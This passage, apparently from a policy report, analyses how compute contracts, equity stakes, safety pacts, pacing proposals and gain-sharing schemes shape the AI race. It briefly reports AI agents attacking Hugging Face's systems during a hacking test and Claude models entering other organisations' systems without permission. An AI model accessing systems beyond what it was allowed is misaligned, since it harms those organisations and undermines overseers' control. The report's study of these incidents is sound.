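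AMD's warrants also give OpenAI, its customer, part of AMD's gains. If large orders from OpenAI raise AMD's share price, the warrants become more valuable, so OpenAI has another reason to order more chips.

### Gains, harm and control

| Arrangement | Who gains from faster deployment | Who bears the harm if haste goes wrong | Who can slow or stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | OpenAI; Microsoft through Azure, its shares and the capped revenue share | OpenAI, its users and the public; Microsoft through its shares and unpaid bills | OpenAI; Microsoft partly, through the capacity it provides |
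| Amazon and Anthropic | Anthropic; Amazon through resale, its shares and use above the minimum | Anthropic, its users and the public; Amazon through its shares and loans | Anthropic; Amazon has no vote, but pays some loans only at capacity targets |
| Google and Anthropic | Anthropic; Google through resale, its investment and use above the minimum | Anthropic, its users and the public; Google through its investment | Anthropic |
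| SpaceXAI and Anthropic | Anthropic; SpaceXAI if Anthropic rents more | Anthropic, its users and the public; SpaceXAI if it loses the rent | Anthropic; SpaceXAI by withdrawing chips after the required notice |
| AMD and OpenAI, 2025 warrants | OpenAI; AMD if OpenAI then needs more chips | OpenAI, its users and the public; AMD if orders fall | OpenAI; AMD partly, through its deliveries |

In every row, the developer decides when to launch. Microsoft's 2026 amendment requires OpenAI's products to appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. The amendment gives Microsoft no vote on whether a product is ready. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Microsoft warned investors that it has "limited ability to control or influence" its partners. It also said it may change how it allocates computing capacity, which could delay a partner's product even without a formal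 veto.

Liability for harm to outsiders is harder to assign. Microsoft has not said in its announcements who would pay if a model caused a disaster, and a shareholder ordinarily risks no more than its investment. Microsoft would bear about a quarter of any fall in OpenAI's value but might bear none of the losses of people who own no shares in either company. The companies make their safety commitments mostly in separate agreements, so a partner could profit from a launch without having promised to help check it.

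### Fixed compute bills

A lab that pays for compute only when it uses it saves money by delaying a product. A lab that has promised to pay regardless saves nothing. Suppose a finished model would earn 100 a month and need compute costing 55:

| How the lab pays for compute | Cost of a one-month delay | Cost of a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only for what it uses | 45 | 135 |
| A fixed bill, with the chips idle | 100 | 300 |
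| A fixed bill, with other work worth 30 a month for the chips | 70 | 210 |

Fixed bills thus raise the cost of extra testing, but by less if the lab can use the chips for something else. They can also make some safety work cheaper, because a lab that has already paid for chips it doesn't need for customers can run more tests on them without paying more for compute.

Anthropic probably has few idle chips now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has had more demand than it could serve. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic delayed a launch, it could use the chips for research or to serve customers of its existing models.

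The pressure may grow as suppliers deliver what Anthropic has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

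A lab with a large cash reserve can keep paying these bills while it waits. A lab that owes 55 a month, has 60 in the bank and earns nothing until it launches can pay only one more bill. It may accept a risky launch because waiting would also ruin it. The attackers in the 2022 contest experiment whose unspent money was at risk were in a similar position.

The type of minimum also matters. If Amazon measures Anthropic's spending only over the whole contract, Anthropic can use less compute this month and more next year without penalty. It can't make up an unused month at SpaceX this way, because it pays rent every month. The SpaceX contract therefore puts more pressure on Anthropic's monthly decisions than the Amazon contract does, although Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract for about $9.3 billion. The Amazon contract lasts until 2036.

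Labs also make these commitments early. Anthropic attributes some of its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Nobody could have tested the models that would run on it then. If those models turn out to need long safety tests, the lab will have set its budget before finding that out.

However, high commitments don't prove that the bills cause fast deployment, because a lab that already plans to grow quickly will order more chips. Anthropic's experience so far fits this explanation at least as well. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55 percent of it a year later, because revenue grew faster than the committed costs.

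### Owning part of a rival

An equity stake gives its holder a reason to compete less hard against the company it partly owns. Suppose a customer pays OpenAI 100 a year for an AI service that costs 20 to run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI pays Azure 40 for the computing, so Azure makes a profit of 20. Microsoft could offer the customer its own model and earn 80 after running costs. With a 24 percent stake in OpenAI, Microsoft would gain less by taking the customer from OpenAI than from a company in which it has no stake.

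| Customer's previous supplier | What Microsoft earned before | What it earns with its own model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with the 20 percent revenue share | 49.6 | 80 | 30.4 |
| OpenAI, with no further revenue share after the cap | 34.4 | 80 | 45.6 |
| A lab with no ties to Microsoft | 0 | 80 | 80 |

In the first row, Microsoft was already earning 20 from the revenue share, 20 from Azure and 9.6 from its stake in OpenAI's remaining profit of 40. Taking this customer from OpenAI is therefore worth less than half as much to Microsoft as taking one from an outsider, so Microsoft should spend less on speed to beat OpenAI than to beat other labs. Most of the difference comes from the revenue share and Azure rather than the stake.

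This restraint applies mostly to Microsoft. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of what Microsoft earned by selling OpenAI's models on Azure, so it lost that share when it took those customers. The April 2026 amendment ended the payment, which gives OpenAI less reason to avoid competing with Microsoft, its largest shareholder.

The stake has not stopped Microsoft from competing either. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft's work on its own advanced models. This is evidence against a complete truce, but Microsoft may also want its own models as insurance against losing access to OpenAI's. Showing that the stake softened competition would require knowing whether Microsoft would have launched sooner or charged less without it.

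Competition regulators have examined these partnerships, mostly under earlier contract terms. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies received equity, revenue rights and some rights of consultation or control, while the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information.

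That information could slow deployment or speed it up. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms can keep a slower pace more easily when they see each other's new AI models early. But a cloud company that learns of a partner's launch in advance could rush out its own product. Equity in the partner gives the company some reason not to, but Amazon, with a stake of at most 12 percent, has much less reason than Microsoft.

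In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The partnership therefore did not qualify for a merger investigation. Since then, Microsoft has lost its exclusive rights and part of its stake, so it probably has less influence over OpenAI's launches now.

### When rivalry breaks an arrangement

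Cursor, a programming tool, let its users work with models from OpenAI and other labs. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, SpaceX obtained an option to buy the company behind it for $60 billion, and had to pay the company $10 billion if it didn't. Completing the purchase therefore cost SpaceX only $50 billion more than declining it.

After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on August 28, 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. The acquisition changed OpenAI's incentives even though Cursor's product was the same. Cursor had been a customer that brought OpenAI revenue, but now any success it had with OpenAI's models would also help a direct competitor.

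Losing access can lead a company to deploy more aggressively. With 76 days between the announcement and the proposed shutoff, Cursor and SpaceX had a reason to finish a replacement by mid-November and less time to test it. This does not establish that they shortened any tests. A longer notice period would reduce this pressure but also give a rival more time to benefit from the access.

SpaceX's rental of computing capacity to Anthropic survived similar hostility, at least through the autumn. Both sides had more to lose, because Anthropic needed chips and SpaceX depended on the rent. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts that circulated in November, the contract would end by mid-2027. Infobae reports that Musk said SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Neither company had announced a cancellation.

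The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the April amendment to the companies' agreement to OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach its Azure contract. The Financial Times had reported that Microsoft was considering legal action. The amendment let OpenAI proceed with a $50 billion Amazon deal, while Microsoft kept its revenue share and no longer risked losing it if OpenAI reached AGI.

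Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and pays other companies to provide the buildings and power. This would make it harder for a rival to slow Anthropic by withdrawing compute, but it also commits Anthropic to more fixed payments in place of contracts it can leave. UA.News reports lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years under the plan.

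### From a contract to a release date

A contract can show that a company would gain from an earlier launch, but proving that it launched earlier for this reason requires other evidence. If OpenAI released products faster after the April 2026 amendment, the cause might have been the amendment's cap on payments, its permission to sell on any cloud, or OpenAI's preparations to offer shares to the public. Comparing release dates before and after April could not separate these effects.

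Amazon's instalments to Anthropic might allow a better test, because each depends on a particular capacity target. If Anthropic repeatedly brought data centres online just before a payment was due, that would be evidence that the payments affected construction. Linking the payments to a model release would still require evidence closer to the decision, such as board minutes, messages between executives or testimony. The most useful record would show that safety staff asked for more time and managers refused because of a payment or compute bill.

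## Safety pacts and restricted releases in the AI industry

Some agreements between AI companies don't divide any money. Members exchange warnings, give selected organisations early access to a model or promise to take the same precautions. A lab that leaves such a safety pact usually owes nothing, whereas one that leaves a compute contract may still owe billions. Safety pacts therefore hold only while members expect to gain more by staying.

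### Warnings between rivals

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement does not limit what members release or when.

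An exchange of fault warnings between labs can survive without fines. Suppose three members each discover one fault a month that also affects the other two. Reporting a fault has a payoff of −1, for staff time and embarrassment, and each warning received has a payoff of 2. A member that reports its own fault and hears about the other two gains 3 a month. If it left and the others stopped warning it, it would gain nothing. But it would do best, with 4 a month, by staying in and keeping quiet about its own faults, and its partners couldn't easily tell that it was withholding warnings.

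Some information is also riskier to share. A lab loses little by describing a trick that criminals use to get around safeguards, but if it reports that an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, it shows its rivals how far ahead it is. Members are probably least willing to share early news of their AI systems, the information that supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that the work had been under way for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared it to the airline industry, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. The comparison fits in that a crash at one airline frightens passengers away from all of them,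 but a lab might win the market by releasing a model before anyone has tested it, which an airline can't do with a new aircraft. Kitson describes no penalties or limits on releases, so a lab that left would mainly lose its partners' help and some of its reputation.

### Early access for protective use

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, was too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. The first partners included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

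Google and Microsoft sell models that compete with Anthropic's, but they also own a lot of software that attackers could break into. Joining gave them a head start on repairs, which they would lose by leaving. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and its private benefits were less certain. It could show large customers what its strongest model could do, learn how the model behaved in real use, and hope that free users would later pay.

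*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

A restricted release, like a coalition whose members hold copies of the same model, is only as secure as its least careful member. If ten organisations each have a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider gain access, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. With 50 organisations it is about 40 percent. Adding members therefore protects more software but makes a leak more likely. Members that treat the model as someone else's property may also guard it less carefully than its owner would. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced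 it.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives selected organisations access for protective use. Labs running two such programmes can restrain each other's excesses or compete for members. A security company that gets a stronger model from OpenAI has less reason to stay with Anthropic, so each lab has a reason to admit more organisations and admit them sooner. Early access is defensive deployment if the lab uses the time to finish its checks, but it is a less obvious form of aggressive deployment if the lab is mainly trying to sign up important customers before the checks are done.

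### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs should improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei proposed three steps:

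1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

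Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for other labs. A lab can do this alone without falling behind, because evaluators require money and some loss of privacy but don't delay its work by months. The second step is to slow down, and a lab that did so alone could lose its position. Rivals are also more likely to trust a lab's promise to slow down if evaluators inside it can report a breach.

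The first replies expressed more support than commitment. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours. Huamani and Chan report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would admit evaluators. He also wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", but did not say by how much.

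Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This differs from Amodei's call to slow down. A lab that withholds a model can do research with the chips it would otherwise use to serve customers, and can use the model to help develop its successor. Customers would see slower deployment while the race between labs continued at the same speed or faster.

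Others refused outright. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would be setting limits for everybody. Miller does not list Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the supporters.

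### What a lab gains by going first

A lab that adopts a burdensome precaution before its rivals do may still benefit from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

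If that is right, safety gives a lab private benefits that no agreement has to divide, and rivals copy the practice to get the same benefits. The evidence is one executive's recollection, though, and TheZvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to say they admire its practices. The mechanism probably works better for evaluators and published risk reports than for delay, because researchers may like working for a careful lab, but many also want to work on the strongest model.

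Amodei also concedes that the leading lab has the most influence over other labs, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argues that stopping while others continue also looks like a bad bet to a lab that expects its rivals to be less careful, which is Tan's "saviour premium".

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

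The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 includes Amodei's idea of outside evaluators but not the limits on speed he had asked for. The next day, Zuckerberg, who had not joined the call for pacing, praised the accord in a post as "a significant positive step" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

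Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories promised to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

The companies agreed to deadlines for their promises on December 3, when they met members of Trump's AI task force. According to Reuters (2026), the signatories agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they would introduce their internal controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By the same day, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

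Outsiders will be able to see whether Meta has hired an auditor much more easily than they can see how thorough the auditor was. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the fees may be large, which gives the auditor some reason to avoid offending its client. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article hostile to the pacing proposal, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or an average of $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator.

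Early experience with evaluators inside the labs is mixed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, Tech Trenches reports, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. TheZvi thinks the labs have not given evaluators the promised employee-like access because they have trade secrets to protect. Even so, a company calling for calm would probably not have chosen to publish METR's finding.

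A signatory to the accord pays for audits and spends some management time on them. In return, it reassures customers and perhaps weakens the case for legislation. Leaving would save the money but embarrass the company in front of the White House. None of this slows the race in Gan's model, so staying in the accord shows little about whether a signatory would hold back. In InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomes the accord but argues that one company breaking its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public.

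### Pauses and releases from August to December

Labs held back in the second half of 2026, mostly without an agreement to do so. The table lists their main pauses alongside releases from the same months.

| Time in 2026 | What labs held back | What labs released |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training and work on its Astra model | OpenAI began releasing Astra in September |
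| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 |
| Mid-October to mid-November | Anthropic disclosed on October 26 that it had delayed training a new model | Google released four Gemini 4 models, the last on November 18; Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 |
| Late November | Anthropic confirmed that the training would start in January, and kept some newer models from general release | |

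*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, is the source for the first pause, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) is the source for the second. Tech Trenches gives the dates for Anthropic. The count of Gemini models comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article that is openly hostile to Amodei, so it deserves some caution.

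Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed a model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic also began a trial rule under which it waits 14 days before using a new leading model to help make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt from this rule.

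Gan's illustrative race gives rough estimates of how a delay would affect a lab that had been level with two rivals. Losing six weeks would cut its chance of winning the contested prize from 33 to 31 percent. Its expected payoff would fall by about 4 percent, counting the value it keeps in any case and the delay in its income. The delay would be worth it for that lab alone if it raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from, for example, 75 to 78 percent. A four-month delay, about as long as Anthropic says it held back Mythos, would cut the lab's chance of winning to 27 percent.

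### Did rivals match the restraint?

Claude Opus 5.5 came out in the same month that OpenAI stopped training, and Google released its Gemini 4 models while Anthropic was preparing to delay. Labs need months to train and test a model, so Anthropic and Google had probably settled most of these releases before the pauses began, and the timing alone doesn't show that either was exploiting a rival's pause. A lab doing that would bring a launch forward, move chips into research or go after the paused lab's customers once it heard the news. None of the accounts above describes a rival doing so, but this is only weak evidence that none did, because a private change of plan would leave little public trace.

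Google's releases did not break any promise either. Hassabis had endorsed a version of pacing and Google had signed the accord, but neither the endorsement nor the accord limited how many models Google could release in a month. If members haven't agreed on what counts as going too fast, they can't tell whether a partner has cheated.

Rivals matched each other more closely on evaluators, which required them to give up less. OpenAI copied Anthropic's commitment almost at once. On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for industry-wide limits. According to A News, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building more powerful systems, and the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor what a model was doing. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September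 pause as a reason for such common standards. It would have had the same reason to say this whether or not anyone had exploited the pause.

No lab announced that it was slowing down because another had. The commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn as Anthropic later gave up. If so, the two closest rivals ended up roughly where they started relative to each other. Anthropic could have been reciprocating, or it could equally have been using some of the time that OpenAI's problems had given it, which would tell us little about what it would do if its rival had not been delayed.

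### Other reasons to wait

Security incidents explain OpenAI's first pause better than any pact does. After its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI had to find out why before training more of them, whatever its competitors were doing. Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one led to Anthropic's delay. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and near misses can influence a company's decisions even if it doesn't consider any one of them the cause.

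Anthropic was also about to sell shares. It disclosed the delay in its share-offering documents on October 26, as a risk to investors. It began trading on November 19, and 11 days later it presented the same delay as a safety measure. Tech Trenches describes a pattern of warnings timed to suit financing and product launches, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this. But the disclosure also supports Anthropic's account, because false statements to investors can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay.

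A company that wants a high price in a share offering has reason to release products that impress investors, but also to avoid an accident just before the sale. OpenAI responded to this tension by postponing its offering. Huamani and Chan report that the company said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

The delay may not have set Anthropic back much, given its training schedule. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't check, because they never saw the original November date, and they won't see the first day of training unless an evaluator reports it. The staff transfers are harder to explain this way. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety, security and monitoring work, and more than 100 are to follow, according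 to InfoCom. If the transfers last, they will reduce Anthropic's research on new capabilities long after the six weeks are over.

### A first step or a closed club

Gomez objected that, under the September proposal, the companies writing the rules would be the ones already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Anthropic, which was leading the race when it asked everyone to slow down and would keep its lead if all labs slowed equally.

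The cost of safety rules can also keep newcomers out. If evaluators cost $200 million a year, a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.4 percent of its revenue on them, while a lab with revenue of $500 million would spend 40 percent. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's proposed law would cover only labs at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt. But a small lab would have to start paying just as it became able to compete with the leaders.

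Anthropic's private lobbying gives this reading some support. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. By November 30, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He may have changed his mind after the criticism or been writing for a different audience.

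Amodei's proposed waiting period is harder to explain as self-protection. He wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. This would most hurt labs where AI already does much of the research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, so Anthropic would lose more than a rival that relied on people, although it could keep using its older models during the wait. A lab that only wanted to burden newcomers could have asked for a rule that hurt it less.

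The gap between those 60 to 90 days and the 14 that Anthropic has adopted could mean that it would wait longer if other labs had to as well, or that it likes the credit for a proposal Congress may never pass. Starting with small promises can be sensible for rivals, because if a lab breaks a 14-day rule, the others learn not to trust it with a 90-day one. But this works only if they find out about the breach. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that the essay doesn't mention a log of what the new model did during the wait or anyone who checks.

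Anthropic has said it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress in January. By then, two months will have passed since its share offering, and OpenAI may have recovered from its own pauses. Extending the delay while a rival was close to a major release would be much better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks were, especially if an evaluator confirmed that the chips had not gone to other capabilities research.

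## Proposed rules for sharing gains among AI developers

Unlike the White House Accord, some proposals would change what labs receive, or how they may use their compute, before anyone knows who will win. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety: they trust each other, gain a lot by cooperating, lose little by holding back alone, gain little by cheating, and all lose heavily if everyone rushes. A sharing rule can change these gains and losses directly but does little to build trust, so most proposals also need someone to enforce them.

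| Proposal | What labs share | When they set the shares | Who enforces it | Race it should slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Very large profits, which go to good causes | Before anyone earns them | Courts | Both, if every rival signs |
| Stop-and-assist pledge | Help for a careful rival that is ahead | Never | Nobody outside the lab | The one between the lab and that rival |
| Cross-shareholding | Ownership of each other | When they exchange stakes | Courts | Inner |
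| Intelsat-style consortium | Investment, returns and votes | When members join, and again later | Member governments | Inner, and outer if members can stop other projects |
| Open research under a treaty | Research findings | No shares to set | The United States and China | Both |
| Compute reallocation | Only a common limit on research | No shares to set | Auditors and regulators | Both, among the labs it covers |

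### The Windfall Clause

Under a Windfall Clause, a developer promises to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and co-authors proposed it in 2020, mainly for fairness. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask whether it would also make an AI race safer. They add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which labs give up safety for speed and "enmity" measures how much worse off a lab is when a rival succeeds instead.

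Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates, and e the enmity between labs. Let d be the fraction of its value that money loses, in a lab's eyes, when it goes to good causes instead of to the lab. If d is 0.4, a donation of 100 is worth 60 to the lab. The clause changes enmity from e to

e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × d)

Each lab values the donations the same no matter who makes them, so labs race only for the rest of the prize. If the winner gives away half and d is 0.4, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.31. But if a lab cares only about its own profits, d is 1 and enmity does not change. The lab races as before because the clause shrinks the winner's and loser's payoffs in the same proportion.

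In Bova and colleagues' main example, two labs have an enmity of 0.5, and the chance of disaster without a clause is 23 percent. If both pledge the whole prize, neither has a reason to cut safety, and both expect to gain as long as d is below about 0.42. With five labs, the race is more dangerous and the limit on d rises to 0.67, so labs have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous.

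A d of 0.42 is still hard to reach, because a lab would have to value a donated dollar at 58 cents, and many investors would not. Two labs that care only about money could instead divide the prize equally between themselves, which makes d 0.5. By the same formulas, both would gain from this split when enmity is 1. A profit pool could therefore restrain selfish labs that a Windfall Clause would not, but it faces much greater legal obstacles.

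A lab that stays out of a gain-sharing agreement could benefit from the signatories' caution without sharing its own gains. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, which binds nobody until every competitor has signed. This protects the labs that sign early, but it also lets any lab block the agreement by refusing to sign, and a lab that expects to win the race may do so.

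### When a leader emerges

Labs would ideally sign a sharing clause before they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues argue that such an early promise is credible because the eventual leader would want a weaker clause but would still prefer the original to none. Their formulas don't support this argument for a pledge of the whole prize. The table sets d to 0.4 and the value of a safe win without any clause to 100.

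| Safety the leader would choose with no clause | Its payoff with no clause | Its payoff if it pledged everything | Smallest pledge that brings full safety | Its payoff with that pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 30 | 60 | 80 percent | 68 |
| 60 percent | 60 | 60 | 53 percent | 79 |
| 90 percent | 90 | 60 | 16 percent | 94 |
| 100 percent | 100 | 60 | None | 100 |

A leader that would choose more than 60 percent safety anyway does better by abandoning the full pledge. In the example with two labs, this happens in 72 percent of races. In 56 percent of races, the leader is far enough ahead that it would choose full safety without any clause, so its leaving is little cause for concern. In another 16 percent, it would want to leave and would then take some risk.

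A pledge that shrinks as the lead grows would avoid most of this. In every row but the last, the leader would rather make the smallest pledge that brings full safety than have no clause. In the last row, it needs no pledge. Reopening the shares can therefore strengthen an agreement if the labs settle the formula in advance and can measure the lead. They would probably argue about that measurement as fiercely as the oil companies argued about their reserves.

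Courts may also be too weak to hold the winner to any formula. O'Keefe and co-authors recognised that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more drastic promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

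The charter offers no share of the gains to a lab that stops racing. Suppose a lab has a 30 percent chance of beating the leader to a prize of 90, and has other business worth 30 whether it wins or not. If both race, there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything. If the lab stops, the chance falls to 20 percent. On average, racing is worth 34.2 to the lab, while stopping is worth only 24.

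If the leader promised the other lab 14 percent of the prize, that lab would do about as well by stopping as by racing. The leader could offer up to 56 percent and still be better off than in a race. Both labs would gain from any share between those figures, so a sharing rule could make the pledge to stop much easier to keep.

The pledge is weak because OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and outsiders have no obvious way to force the decision. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the pledge, and in 2026 it went on releasing models that compete with Anthropic's and Google's while working with both companies on safety. Since 2018 it has also taken on obligations that would be hard to reconcile with stopping competition, including a revenue share owed to Microsoft through 2030. The charter is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI's founders intended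 than of what the company would do now.

### Cross-shareholding

Labs could instead exchange shares. Existing equity stakes in AI developers are mostly held by cloud and chip companies, whereas under cross-shareholding each lab would own part of its competitors. Like Microsoft with its stake in OpenAI, a lab would then gain less by taking customers from a partner than from an outsider. This would slow the race between partners but not their race with outsiders.

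Exchanging shares has some practical advantages over dividing a particular pool of money. A stake covers all of a partner's business, so nobody has to decide which profits came from the joint work. Courts already know how to protect shareholders. If the labs' shares trade publicly, investors also set a price for them, though it may be inaccurate.

An agreement is most likely to fail over the price at which labs exchange shares. A lab with a secret breakthrough will refuse a valuation that ignores it, and the other labs can infer from the refusal that it expects to do well. The labs with the most to gain from racing would be the hardest to recruit, just as the best fishers at Chignik tended to stay out of the equal split. Exchanging stakes early helps, but a lab can sell its stake later unless the agreement forbids it. A lab planning a major launch would have good reason to sell, and could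 then race at full speed.

### Intelsat as a model

Some proposals would have countries build advanced AI together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership among the United States, its allies and private companies that would pool compute for the largest training runs. Access to advanced chips would be a key incentive to join. Kapelko's calculations showed that pooling compute can lead to dangerous systems sooner, so such a project needs rules for using the compute as well as for dividing the returns.

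Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, uses Intelsat as a model for sharing gains among AI developers. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Members invested capital and received financial returns, satellite service and free access to all inventions. They voted in proportion to their expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes.

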